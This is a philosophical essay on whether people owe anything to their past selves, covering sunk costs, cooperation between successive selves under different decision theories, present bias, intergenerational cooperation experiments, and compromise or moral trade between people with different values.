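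There is no contradiction here, because it is consistent for Blandine to join and consistent for her not to. But a reason that nobody can ever act on is strange. The problem depends on how much fulfilling the wish is worth. If it were worth only 3, the girl would still be 2 worse off after Blandine joined, so she would still have made a sacrifice. The dilemma arises when honouring the wish would make up for the whole cost, which is when it would seem most worthwhile.

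Pettigrew can avoid the dilemma because, on his definition, the girl's expectations and intentions determine whether she made a sacrifice, and Blandine can't change those. But the girl who practised in the hope of joining a band then no longer counts as having made a sacrifice.

Another reply is that Blandine's reason comes from the effort itself, whatever its outcome. The girl spent those Saturdays practising whether or not Blandine joins. Two of Pettigrew's own examples seem to support this. You owe equal consideration to two friends who each spend a week planning you a birthday surprise, even if one happens to have the better idea. The same goes for two strangers who spend an afternoon looking for your lost son, even though only one finds him.

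But the friends and the strangers were making an effort for you, whereas the girl was practising for a future that she wanted for herself. If a farmer drains his own field and keeps yours dry as well, his hard work doesn't oblige you to do what he wants. Effort isn't always a sacrifice, either. The girl could have worked just as hard whether she loved practising or hated it, but if she loved every minute, we feel much less strongly that Blandine owes her something. We seem to have been impressed by the girl's sacrifice, which success would make up for.

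It seems better to give up the idea of repayment. A lifeguard has a reason to save a swimmer because he would otherwise drown, and the fact that her rescue prevents this doesn't mean she had no reason to attempt it. Blandine's reason could likewise be that the girl's years of practice will otherwise have been a loss, and preventing that loss wouldn't undermine the reason. But this is an ordinary reason to benefit someone. The girl's sacrifice determines how much is at stake for her and doesn't create a special debt.

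### Sunk costs

Economists would say that the girl's Saturdays are a sunk cost, one that nobody can recover, and that a rational person ignores such costs. Kauppinen agrees about many cases. Suppose you have paid $120 to see one band, and then somebody gives you a free ticket for a band you like much better on the same night. You should see the band you prefer, because the $120 is gone either way. But on Kauppinen's account, a past investment is a sunk cost only if nothing you can do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you.

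Kauppinen gives the example of Jerry, a lawyer and former addict with job offers from two charities. One helps immigrants, and the other helps inner-city teenagers, many of whom have problems with drugs or alcohol. Jerry would be equally happy and do equal good in either job. But the teenagers would benefit from what he learned in his worst years, so those years would have contributed to something worthwhile. Kauppinen thinks this gives Jerry a self-interested reason to choose the teenagers, even if he could take a pill that made him forget that part of his past. In another example, Kathy, a biologist, has spent nine years on a successful campaign against a cattle feed that makes the animals suffer. If she takes a lavish job with the company that sells the feed, the company will quickly reverse her achievement. Kauppinen would advise her to turn the job down for her own sake.

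To explain these cases, Kauppinen appeals to what it is for an agent with long-term aims to flourish. On his view, it is good for us when our actions contribute to success in worthwhile aims, and success matters more when we have earned it. He compares two women who each come home from Peru with a complete dinosaur skeleton. One planned the expedition, raised the money and dug for two weeks. The other sat outside a bar while a stray dog brought her the bones one at a time. Success is better for the first woman than for the second, and failure would also have been worse for her.

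This doesn't amount to respecting a past self's preferences. Kauppinen agrees with Brandt about the roller-coaster and holds that satisfying a past preference has no value in itself. Jerry's main project in his youth was getting drunk, and helping teenagers doesn't complete that project. According to Kauppinen, Dorsey thinks we can benefit a past self only by advancing projects or satisfying attitudes she had at the time. For Kauppinen, a new purpose can also redeem an old effort. Blandine might therefore give the girl's practice some value by bringing the discipline it taught her to physics, though the girl would probably not have seen this as taking her wishes seriously.

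Thomas Kelly offered an earlier defence in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). He argued that a person can reasonably want past sacrifices, her own or other people's, not to have been in vain, and that her present actions can determine whether they were. As Kauppinen notes, Kelly distinguished this motive from going to the worse concert to avoid feeling bad about wasting the ticket, which is a concern about future feelings.

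Ryan Doody defended a different motive in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* (2019). He argued that people can reasonably want others to be able to tell a flattering story about their lives, one in which they haven't wasted years on a mistake, and that this desire sometimes gives them a reason to continue a project. If he is right, Blandine may have a reason to keep up her music, but it concerns her reputation now. A convincing lie about her schooldays might help her reputation equally well without doing anything for her younger self.

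Views like Kauppinen's can easily become an excuse for never giving up. If effort raises the stakes, a novelist has more at stake in an unpublished book after twenty years than after ten. Kauppinen can still advise her to stop, because another decade of rejection has probably lowered her chances. If the stakes have risen from 10 to 20 while the chance of success has fallen from 30 to 10 per cent, the expected value of success has fallen from 3 to 2. But she has to estimate that chance herself, and she may overestimate it because she badly wants her twenty years not to have been a waste.

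### Expecting from later selves what one denies to earlier ones

Even if Blandine can still do the girl some good, she may not see why she should. Dorsey's *Prudence and past selves* (2018) argues that we can benefit our past selves in at least two ways, and that the usual accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate such benefits. Kauppinen sets out Dorsey's argument for caring about one of them, the success of one's projects. Someone who starts to knit a sweater needs her later selves to finish it, and she expects them to recognise the effort she has put in. But her earlier selves started projects too. If she ignores those projects and expects her later selves to complete hers, she is like someone who expects others to return her favours but doesn't return theirs. Because this is an argument about fairness, it would apply even if honouring her earlier selves' projects did nothing to make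 her later selves more reliable.

Kauppinen objects that Dorsey needs the knitter's selves to be both separate and the same. If they are separate, she neglects someone else when she ignores her past self, and it is hard to see why that would be imprudent. If they are one person, there is no puzzle, because the past self's good is her own good at an earlier time, and she has the same reason to care about it as about her good next year.

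The objection to separate selves is less damaging if we are looking for a moral reason. We criticise a driver who expects others to let him into the traffic but never lets anyone in, although he and they are different people. (Kauppinen doubts that momentary selves could have duties to each other, but a girl who practised for years wasn't momentary.)

If the selves are one person, that person may have reason to care as much about the past as about the future, even though most of us would rather have been to the dentist yesterday than have to go tomorrow. Parfit noticed that we don't feel this way about shame, and Kauppinen uses the point. Having done something disgraceful is just as mortifying as being about to do it. So a preference for past pains over future ones doesn't show that past successes and failures matter less. Even the preference about pain is difficult to defend. Podgorski (2025),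 in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to explain why we should care when our experiences happen.

Blandine can also resist Dorsey's argument by pointing out that it applies to her only if she expects her later selves to continue with physics even after they come to find it pointless. If she would be content for a future Blandine to give up physics and open a bakery, she can give up music without a double standard. Many people think this way about their careers, though probably fewer do about their marriages or moral causes.

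Kauppinen would also let her study physics, despite his concern for past effort. He imagines a man who grew up in a cult and spent his teenage years filling a lake with rubbish, but who now develops recyclable solar cells. The man clearly shouldn't go back to the lake. But if he had abandoned the solar cells to join the cult, Kauppinen thinks it would be better for him to complete them, because they were the more worthwhile project. When the old and new projects are equally worthwhile, the man should normally pursue the new one, since plans can only guide a life if they rule out competing plans.

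### Abandoned wishes and the wishes of the dead

Austin Chen was confirmed as a Catholic at seventeen, which committed him to attending Mass every Sunday for life. In *What We Owe the Past*, he explains that at twenty-seven he had a more complicated relationship with the Church but still went almost every week. He went partly because he found it worthwhile and partly because he wanted his thirty-seven-year-old self to take his present commitments seriously. He also thought that ignoring the values of the boy he had been would be "a kind of murder", since it would erase what was left of that boy. He thought the obligation had limits, but an hour a week seemed reasonable to him.

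Many commenters on the post disagreed. One asked why Chen, if he meant this literally, wasn't calling for anyone who changes their mind to go to prison. Another thought that we owe our past selves nothing, though they can inform our decisions. A third described someone who vows at twenty to support a charity and learns at thirty that it does harm. But that person learned something new, so the example doesn't help with a boy who knew what he was promising and simply cared about different things.

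Another commenter pointed out that if the man of twenty-seven is a different person from the boy, the boy's wish gives him no more reason to go to Mass than a dead friend's wish would, and that if he is the same person, he has a right to change his mind. This is a good objection to Chen's weekly hour, but it assumes that the wishes of the dead don't bind us, and many people think that some of them do. One of the post's defenders found it counterintuitive to deny that we have any obligation to carry out a parent's last wish, but admitted that it was also counterintuitive to defer to one's past self after a change of mind. These intuitions are hard to reconcile with the parity thesis, because the parent and the past self are equally beyond our help.

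The obvious explanation is that the parent died still wanting something, whereas we have given up our own old wishes. Pettigrew denies that this difference matters. If Blandine is a series of selves, the girl who loved music never changed her mind and ceased to exist with her values intact, much as Roshni's grandmother did. He suspects the cases feel different because we tend to treat values as opinions about what is worthwhile. Blandine has presumably already taken her earlier opinions into account, but Roshni may still have something to learn from her grandmother's. However, someone who sees Blandine as one person who changed her mind won't accept his comparison.

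There is also a social reason to respect the wishes of the dead. One commenter argued that people are more willing to save and build things if they expect others to carry out their wills. Our past selves are not part of any such institution.

The difference also comes partly from what people usually ask for. Parents' last wishes tend to be about a funeral, some property or the care of a relative, while our own abandoned wishes are often about how we should live now. If a dying father asks his daughter, who is already establishing herself as a musician, to become an accountant, few of us would think she has to. His wish seems to have little more authority than Blandine's old one.

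One can also make the past self's wish more like a typical wish of the dead. Munch, in *What We Owe Past Selves*, gives the example of Viola, who keeps a secret diary. Steve would wrong her by reading it, and it hardly seems to matter if she died two days before. Munch assumes that the dead can have a right to privacy and argues that past selves can have one too. In another example, an old man entertains his grandchildren with stories about his youth that, as a shy and private young man, he would never have wanted anyone to hear. Munch thinks the old man wrongs the young man. If the young man had died and a friend had revealed the same secrets years later, we would blame the friend.

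Munch also thinks that someone who loses almost all his memories in an accident shouldn't read his old diary to find out who he was. Many readers will find this hard to accept and may decide that the argument contains a mistake. Perhaps a later self inherits the right to give permission, as heirs inherit property. Munch replies that the power to waive a dead person's rights doesn't always pass to the heirs, and that their interests can conflict with the dead person's. Still, the grandfather has a better excuse than the friend, because the secrets are about his own life and he is the one whose grandchildren may think less of him.

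Munch concedes that the earlier self's wishes needn't always take priority. But the young man's wish is much easier to grant than the young Blandine's wish for a career in music, because the grandfather only has to tell a different story.

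## Cooperation between an agent's successive selves

The grandfather who keeps his younger self's secrets gives up a good story for someone who will never thank him. A person who cares only about his present goals would need another reason to keep them. The commenter under Christiano's post thought the benefits of cooperation could be that reason.

Cooperation usually depends on getting something in return. Suppose the midnight creature can spend part of each day laying in supplies for the next day's creature. By its own standards, each creature loses 1 unit by helping and gains 3 by being helped. If every creature helps, each ends up with 2, apart from the first, which receives nothing, and the last, which has nobody to help. If none helps, they all end up with 0. But when Tuesday's creature decides, it has already received whatever Monday's left for it, and it will be gone before Wednesday's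 could do anything in return. Whatever Monday's creature did, Tuesday's is better off by 1 if it doesn't help.

A later self can still advance an earlier self's goals, such as by finishing the mural. But Monday's creature can no longer act by then, so it can't withhold its help from a successor that fails to do so.

Whether an agent can get around this depends partly on how it should make choices. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best results. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it was going to perform, given everything this would tell it about the world. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai devised, it should follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations, where a policy specifies an act for each thing the agent might observe. The three theories agree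 about most everyday choices, but they differ when what one agent does is evidence of what another has done, or when someone has predicted what the agent will do.

### Helping as evidence of having received help

Christiano suggested that the creature's decisions on different days might be correlated. Its goals change at midnight, but it may reason about them the same way each day. If Tuesday's creature decides to help Wednesday's, that is some evidence that Monday's creature decided to help Tuesday's.

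Let p be the probability that Monday's creature helped if Tuesday's helps, and q the probability that it helped if Tuesday's doesn't. Tuesday's creature can expect 3p − 1 if it helps and 3q if it doesn't, so evidential decision theory says it should help when p − q is more than 1/3. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, it can expect 1.4 from helping and 0.6 from not helping. A causal decision theorist will reply that nothing Tuesday's creature does can change what Monday's did, so helping just leaves it 1 worse off.

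Even on evidential decision theory, Tuesday's creature has this reason to help only while it doesn't know what Monday's creature did. Once it looks in the cupboard, the probability that Monday's creature helped is close to 1 or 0, whatever Tuesday's creature does next. Another commenter raised this objection, and Christiano agreed that the cooperation would work only for updateless agents, or for agents who suspect they exist only in someone's imagination.

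Strong evidence of what an earlier self did can have the same effect as looking. Suppose that Tuesday's creature, with p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, finds a receipt that is nine times as likely to be there if Monday's creature helped as if it didn't. Then p rises to about 0.97 and q to about 0.69. The gap between them narrows to 0.28, which is below 1/3, so Tuesday's creature should stop helping. Equally strong evidence that Monday's creature did nothing would leave the same gap. Since most people know a good deal about what their earlier selves did for them, correlation gives them little reason to help their later selves.

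The argument is stronger when an agent does the favour for a past self. Suppose Tuesday's creature would lose 1 by sparing Monday's mural and gain 3 if Wednesday's creature spared its dance floor. Tuesday's choice is evidence about a choice that Wednesday's creature has not yet made, so Tuesday's creature cannot check the outcome first. The threshold is still 1/3. Austin Chen reasoned somewhat like this about going to Mass. On evidential decision theory, a selfish agent may have a better reason to respect its past selves' projects than to prepare for its future selves, but only if it cares what happens to its own projects after it has gone. On causal decision theory, it has a reason to respect its past selves' projects only if its example will influence its successor.

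### Repaying a self who saw it coming

Christiano also suggested that Monday's creature may be good at predicting what Tuesday's will do. Suppose Monday's creature will leave supplies only if it predicts that Tuesday's will return the help by working on the mural, at a loss of 1 to Tuesday's creature. Let r be the probability that the prediction is correct. If Tuesday's policy is to return the help, it receives supplies with probability r and then gains 3 − 1 = 2, so it can expect 2r. If its policy is never to return the help, it receives supplies only when Monday's creature predicts wrongly, so it can expect 3(1 − r). Returning the help is the better policy when 2r is greater than 3 − 3r, so r must be above 60 per cent. At 90 per cent, the creature that returns the help can expect 1.8 and the one that doesn't can expect 0.3.

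But by Tuesday, it is already settled whether the supplies are in the cupboard. If they are, Tuesday's creature can keep all 3 units of benefit or give one up, and under both causal and evidential decision theory it should keep them all. If Monday's creature predicts this, it will leave nothing. Only an updateless agent can expect to receive the help, because no other agent would repay it afterwards.

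The best policy isn't always kind. In *Updateless Decision Theory*, the forum writers abramdemski and JoshuaFox give the example of Alice, who threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose he then steals something small. Under causal decision theory, Alice should let it go, since revenge would now only leave her worse off. Under updateless decision theory, she may have reason to carry out the threat if Bob would seldom steal from someone who carries out such threats. Likewise, Tuesday's creature, if updateless, might adopt a policy of painting over the mural whenever Monday's creature leaves it no supplies. Monday's creature would then have a reason to help, but helping for that reason is closer to giving in to extortion than to respecting anyone's preferences.

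Choosing a whole policy can also help selves whose preferences don't conflict. In another example from abramdemski and JoshuaFox, an agent sees how a coin has landed and then chooses between $10 and $20. It gets nothing if a simulated copy that saw the opposite result would choose differently. An agent that considers only what to do after heads might take the $10 because it expects its copy to do the same. An agent that chooses one policy for both results will always take the $20.

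### Two transparent boxes

Christiano introduced the midnight creature to explain the transparent Newcomb problem. In this puzzle, you may take the contents of either or both of two transparent boxes. The small box always contains $1,000. The big box contains $10,000 if a very accurate predictor expected you to leave the small box alone whatever you saw in the big one, and is otherwise empty. You see that the big box is empty.

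According to both causal and evidential decision theory, you should take the $1,000, since otherwise you get nothing. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who always leave the $1,000 get $9,900 on average (0.99 × 10,000), while people who always take it get $1,100 (0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000). An updateless agent therefore leaves the $1,000, even when it can see that it will gain nothing by doing so.

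Christiano thinks that the puzzle comes from an ambiguity about what you want. Before you look, you care about all the people you might turn out to be, in proportion to how likely they are. When you see the empty box, you stop caring about the version of you who sees a full one. Your preferences have changed, much as the creature's do at midnight, except that a piece of news changed them and not the clock. (An evidential decision theorist could therefore avoid the problem by keeping her eyes shut.)

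The change is less certain for someone who would spend the money on other people. She may continue to care about people in the world where the box was full, in which case leaving the $1,000 serves something she still wants. Christiano concludes that most of what we call updateless behaviour comes from having consistent preferences of this kind. He doesn't think that someone whose concern has narrowed makes a mistake by taking the money. This implies that if Tuesday's creature now cares only about its own prospects, the fact that it was better off yesterday as a repayer gives it no reason to repay today.

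### Whether a later self has to keep to the plan

DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion from time-slice rationality. The person who thinks about the boxes beforehand and the person who looks into them have mostly the same values but different evidence, and no third point of view has authority over both. If their choices together leave them worse off than they needed to be, that outcome results from two agents' decisions, and neither could entirely control it. The earlier agent may intend for the later one to leave the small box, but that intention doesn't oblige the later agent to leave it, just as declaring support for a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it. If the earlier agent can actually bind the later one, he should, and updateless decision theory is then unnecessary.

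Yet people often carry out their earlier intentions. DiGiovanni replies that in most such cases nothing relevant has changed since the person formed the intention, or the intention has already settled what she will do. In other cases the later self has her own reasons to follow through. Someone who has talked herself into going to the gym finds, once she is on her way, that working out is easier than turning back. It is much harder to imagine someone talking herself into leaving an open box full of money and then feeling worse about taking it.

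In a related case, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and takes him to the city only because he predicts that the man will pay him when they arrive. Joe Carlsmith observed that the man in the desert would gladly have rigged a bomb to blow off his own arm if he didn't pay, and asked why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a case in which the man's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets them in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn it.

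An updateless theorist can point to a difference between the two cases. The driver was predicting what the son would do, so no policy of the mother's could have helped save the son. If the driver had stopped only because he foresaw that she would burn the money, her case would be like her son's, and many people would feel less sure that she should refuse.

Causal decision theorists hold that one shouldn't choose an act that one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. Arif Ahmed challenges them by arguing that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post on his book, replies that a person controls only her present choice and should treat her later acts as she would treat someone else's.

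It can still make sense to want to be updateless. DiGiovanni allows that it might be reasonable to convince oneself of the theory beforehand. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky claims that causal and evidential agents able to modify themselves would choose to imitate an agent that follows his own, closely related theory. The usual reply, set out in *On Functional Decision Theory*, is that it is sometimes better to be irrational, as it was for the man who took a drug to defeat a robber.

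DiGiovanni also worries that people overestimate how far their intentions commit them. Someone who leaves the $1,000 out of loyalty to a "commitment" she could have broken loses the money, and may never have had the benefit that a real commitment would have brought. The midnight creature is in an even worse position, because although Monday's creature can resolve that Tuesday's will repay it, Tuesday's creature didn't make that resolution and has no interest in art.

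### A compromise made in advance

An agent who expects its values to change can sometimes limit the change. Christiano thinks the case for doing so is unusually strong when the agent doesn't know in which direction its values will change.

Suppose a woman likes music and gardens equally, and expects to care about only one of them by fifty, with an even chance of each. If she comes to love music, she will live in a city full of it, where she could add either 1 unit of music or 3 of garden. If she comes to love gardens, she will live in the country, where she could add either 1 unit of garden or 3 of music. If each possible later self follows her own taste, the expected result is 0.5 units of music and 0.5 of garden. If each instead provides what the other would have wanted, the expected result is 1.5 units of each, which is three times as good by the younger woman's standards.

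She can bring it about without keeping her tastes exactly as they are. If her later self in the city still gives gardens more than a quarter of the total weight, 3 units of garden will outweigh 1 unit of music, and she will plant. Christiano thought it worth making a sacrifice to replace a gamble between two sets of values with a suitable mixture of them. He was much less sure that an agent should make sacrifices to stop its values from changing in general, unless the sacrifices were very small.

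A commenter doubted that the woman would need to fix her values. The commenter argued that when a trade would benefit both of her possible later selves, they are probably similar enough to make it through correlated choices, provided they follow evidential decision theory. This seems right if both selves will exist. In Christiano's copying case, one copy might come to love music in the city while the other came to love gardens in the country. Each could give up 1 unit of its own good to provide 3 for the other, and each should do so if this raises the probability that the other will do the same by more than 1/3. Neither needs to know the other's choice before making its own.

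But if there is only one woman, she will turn out to love either music or gardens, and nobody with the other taste will exist. If she loves music and plants a garden, she gives up 1 unit of music, and no garden lover can return the favour. Only her younger self, who liked both, gets what she wanted. The music lover has a reason to plant the garden if she is updateless or if she still cares about gardens, and fixing her values was meant to ensure that she would.

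The commenter also noticed that fixing one's values does more than secure trades. Suppose there are two copies again, but the one in the country is a poor musician and can add only to the gardens. Fixed values would have the copy in the city plant 3 units of garden and get nothing in return. The original woman would approve, since 4 units in total are better than 2, but a copy that cared only about music would never agree to it. The commenter expected that trades which benefit everyone would be a small part of what an agent gained by fixing its values. Transfers like this one, and changes in which selves come to exist, would account for most of the rest. (He thought that doing it still seemed fine.)

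### Present bias as a game between selves

Most people's selves have more in common than a music lover and a garden lover do. Economists have mainly studied selves who want the same things but disagree about when to pay for them. *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models* (Shefrin, 2025) recounts that Robert Strotz began this work in 1956. Strotz noticed that people deliberately limit what they can do later. For example, they join Christmas savings clubs that pay poor interest, and academics ask for nine months' salary in twelve instalments. He showed that a person who applies the same discounting rule from each new date will stick to her plans only if the discounting is exponential.

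The formula that economists now use most comes from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, and David Laibson made it popular in the 1990s. A person's utility today is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is how well things go today, u₁ how well they go tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ discounts each further day by the same proportion. The factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces everything that isn't happening today. When β is 1, the discounting is exponential and the person's selves agree.

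Suppose going for a run gives a woman a utility of −4 today and 6 tomorrow, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Running today is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 to her, so she stays at home. But a run on any later day is worth ½ × (−4 + 6) = 1 to her now, so she hopes to run every day from tomorrow. She never runs, because her preferences are the same each morning.

Foresight doesn't help her much. Economists often treat the selves as players in a game, each choosing her best response to what she expects the later ones to do. If the woman has thirty days in which she could run, her self on the last day won't run, whatever the others have done. Her self on the day before can't change that, so she won't run either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Yet all thirty would be better off if they all ran. The first would lose 1 from her own run and gain 29 from the others, and each of the rest would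 also benefit from the previous day's run. Shefrin proves more generally that with hyperbolic discounting, which marks rewards down steeply at first and then more slowly, the plan that a foresighted person can keep to is worse, by the standards of all her selves, than some other plan.

It is hard to tell from people's behaviour how much their successive selves disagree. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that ordinary choice data allow a precise estimate of the product of β (present bias) and δ (standard discounting), but poor estimates of each separately. Someone who values tomorrow half as much as today may be in conflict with her later selves or may just be very impatient. Abbring and his colleagues suggest that studying whether people restrict their own future options would be more promising,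 since a merely impatient person would have no reason to do so.

Shefrin thinks the model of selves playing a game is elegant but describes poorly how people decide. He thinks the evidence better fits a model in which two systems, one deliberate and one impulsive, operate in a person at the same time. He developed that model with Richard Thaler, so he isn't a neutral judge. If he is right, the woman's decision to stay at home is better explained by a conflict between these two systems that morning than by a conflict with her self of the day before.

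### Willpower as a bargain

Some people do run every day, though the woman's selves never would if each just made the best of what she expected the others to do. In his book *Breakdown of Will*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie tried to explain how people manage it. *On Defecting On Yourself*, an online essay, retells his example of a sober alcoholic who is close to relapse. He would much rather stay sober than go back to drinking, but it seems even better to have one last binge today and then stay sober from tomorrow. Tomorrow's self, however, will be much like today's and will have the same thought. If he drinks today, he can no longer easily believe that he will stop tomorrow, especially if he has just passed up a natural starting point such as New Year. He can settle into never drinking or into always drinking, but drinking "just this once" isn't a stable choice.

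The runner can use the same idea. Running today leaves her worse off by 1 on balance, and each later run is worth 1 to her now. If thirty later runs remain, today's run is worthwhile if it raises the probability of each by more than 1/30, or about 3 percentage points. That is far less than the midnight creature needed, because today's choice bears on so many later ones. As with Monday's mural, today's choice is evidence about choices that nobody has made yet. Even a causal decision theorist can accept the argument if missing a run damages the runner's confidence and so makes her later selves more likely to give up.

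The same mechanism can keep a bad habit going. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes someone who is terrified of poisoned food. The peace of mind is worth the effort of testing one meal, but not of testing every meal for the rest of his life. He would like to test this meal and then never worry again, but he will want the same thing at the next meal. Again, the only stable choices are to test every meal or to test none, and this time testing none is better.

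One reader of the essay rejected the idea of bargaining. He thought of himself as a single being who extends through time, so his self today and his self tomorrow should no more conflict than his left and right hands. He goes to the gym because he decided yesterday that he would. When someone asked whether this view made it mysterious that people have such conflicts at all, he answered that "Not today, but tomorrow I really will!" is an obvious mistake that one shouldn't make. This may be excellent advice for people who can follow it, but it doesn't explain why so many people can't.

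Ainslie's bargain also needs a goal that all the parties share. Each of the alcoholic's selves wants him to end up sober, so each has something to lose if the bargain collapses. The midnight creature's selves share no goal, and a failure on Tuesday wouldn't make Wednesday's self less confident of getting anything it wants.

### People who leave something for their successors

Nobody can experiment on the midnight creature, but some researchers have studied successive groups of people who can't repay what earlier groups leave them. In 2014, Hauser and colleagues had a series of groups take turns drawing on a common resource. Each group could use it up, which earned its members the most money, or leave enough for the next group. When the members decided individually how much to take, the resource almost never lasted.

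A minority of players exhausted the resource. Martin Nowak, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2014) that typically four players in a group acted generously and the fifth took as much as possible. Players who took the maximum often did so because they feared that others in their group were taking more than their share. When the group set how much everyone could take by a vote that bound every member, the resource consistently lasted. Voting let the majority restrain the greedy, and it reassured people who would hold back only if others did.

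Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, found that groups seldom provided enough for their successors when members could not punish one another, and that allowing punishment only partly solved the problem. *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation* notes that some democratic arrangements can backfire, for example when elected representatives decide for everyone else.

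A single self resembles a group with one member. It has no other members to fear or outvote, so neither the main obstacle in Hauser's experiment nor its remedy applies. The experiment is still relevant because most players gave up money for strangers who could do nothing for them in return. This is evidence that people don't need reciprocity to leave something behind. It isn't evidence that an agent who cares only about its own goals has any reason to do so, because the generous players presumably cared about the next group or about being fair.

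People may also treat their successors as their predecessors treated them, whether well or badly. *A Golden Rule over Time* (Wade-Benzoni, 2002) reports four studies of conflicts between generations, in which the behaviour of earlier generations influenced how the present one treated later ones. Tuesday's creature can't help Monday's in return, but it could adopt the rule of helping Wednesday's if Monday's helped it. Unlike the argument from correlation, this rule depends on the creature having looked in the cupboard, because that is how it learns whether Monday's helped. But the rule is fragile. If each day's creature has a one in twenty chance of failing to help for some unrelated reason, the helping will more likely than not have stopped within two weeks, and nothing in the rule would restart it.

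Making sacrifices for future generations is only partly like making them for one's own future self. *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior* (Wade-Benzoni and Tost, 2009), a review of this research, finds no role for reciprocity in choices that affect only one's own future. It also finds that people tend to prefer a benefit now when they aren't sure a sacrifice will benefit them later, but can feel more responsible for future people when they aren't sure those people will get any benefit at all.

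People also care whether they might be the ones who benefit. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some participants an even chance of passing the resource on to themselves in the next generation. These participants generally cooperated more, although the effect disappeared when the researchers played them the sound of people chatting. But participants played for money in both generations, so their goals stayed the same. The chance of passing the resource on to themselves might have influenced them less if they had expected to want something quite different in the next generation.

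## Cooperation between agents with different values

People who are alive at the same time can reward and punish one another, which the midnight creature's selves can't do, so it is easier to argue that respecting others' preferences is in one's own interest. A woman who cares nothing for her neighbours' goals may still do better if she respects them. Doing so can help her avoid a damaging conflict, lead to trades that benefit both sides, and strengthen a general norm that protects her own goals too.

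### Competing for converts

Suppose one group in a town wants to plant woodland and another wants to restore old buildings. Each has 10 units of money to spend on its projects or on winning over the town's 100 undecided residents. The residents divide between the groups in proportion to what each spends on campaigning, or equally if neither campaigns. Each group values winning over one resident as much as spending half a unit on its projects.

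| | Buildings group spends nothing on converts | Buildings group spends 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Woodland group spends nothing on converts** | Woodland: 35, Buildings: 35 | Woodland: 10, Buildings: 50 |
| **Woodland group spends 10** | Woodland: 50, Buildings: 10 | Woodland: 25, Buildings: 25 |

Whatever the other group does, each group does better by spending 10 than by spending nothing. But if both spend 10, each wins 50 residents, the same as if neither had campaigned, and neither group plants trees or mends roofs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A truce would give each group 35 instead of 25, but it would be fragile, because a group that spends a single unit wins the whole town from an opponent that spends nothing. The opponent's best response to that single unit would be to spend 6. The first group would then do best to spend 10, and the second to match it.

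Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, considered altruists who try to change society's long-term values, for example by making people care more about animals or God. He thought this was unlikely to be a reasonable goal and wouldn't be particularly desirable even if possible.

Brian Tomasik had recommended something very similar on his website, Reducing Suffering. He reasoned that nearly everyone already wants to prevent human extinction, so someone with an unusual value will achieve more by promoting that value. He thought a multi-million-dollar organisation would be lucky to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1 per cent, but might increase the number of people who held a rare value by 1, 5 or 10 per cent. He considered the objection that if everyone reasoned this way, they would all promote their own values and neglect a shared danger. He replied that one person's decision has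 little effect on what others do.

Tomasik at first resisted the arguments in Christiano's post, but he came to find the strategic value of compromise more persuasive than he had realised. He added a note to his essay withdrawing its advice to the extent that it encouraged people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas. He made an exception for using logical arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thought they should welcome. This exception could cover a great deal of campaigning, since many campaigners believe they are helping people in this way. To test whether it covers the woodland group, one could ask whether the group would consider its money well spent if a resident listened carefully, thought it over and joined the other side.

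A truce also favours whoever is ahead. Suppose 99 of the 100 residents already prefer old buildings, and a truce would leave them that way. The woodland group would then have one convert and 10 units for trees, worth 10.5 in total, whereas an all-out campaign would still bring it 25. It has no reason to accept unless the other group concedes something worth at least 14.5. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes a similar point about the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering, which is small but may grow. He wouldn't compromise early on its behalf for too little in return. Early opponents of slavery were in much the same position, and few people now wish those opponents had agreed to a truce.

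Changing people's values may also take less from rival causes than the town example suggests. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* raises the point that fairly little concern for suffering might go a long way. If so, a campaign could do a lot of good by persuading people to care slightly more about suffering while keeping most of their existing values.

### Trading with people who disagree

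People with different values can gain by doing things for each other, as well as by agreeing not to waste money opposing each other. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who wants fewer animals to suffer, and her friend Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but he wouldn't much mind giving up meat. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Both think their agreement makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

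Even direct opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They could instead give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Suppose each thinks their own side uses money twice as effectively as the other. Each would then regard the two original donations as equivalent to giving $500 to their own side. Each should still prefer the trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

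Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Paul needs to know that Victoria is paying what she promised, which she can show him with receipts. He also needs to know that she wouldn't have given the money anyway, and Victoria herself may not be sure. In 2012 the website Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the money to charities. It closed before anyone could trade, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

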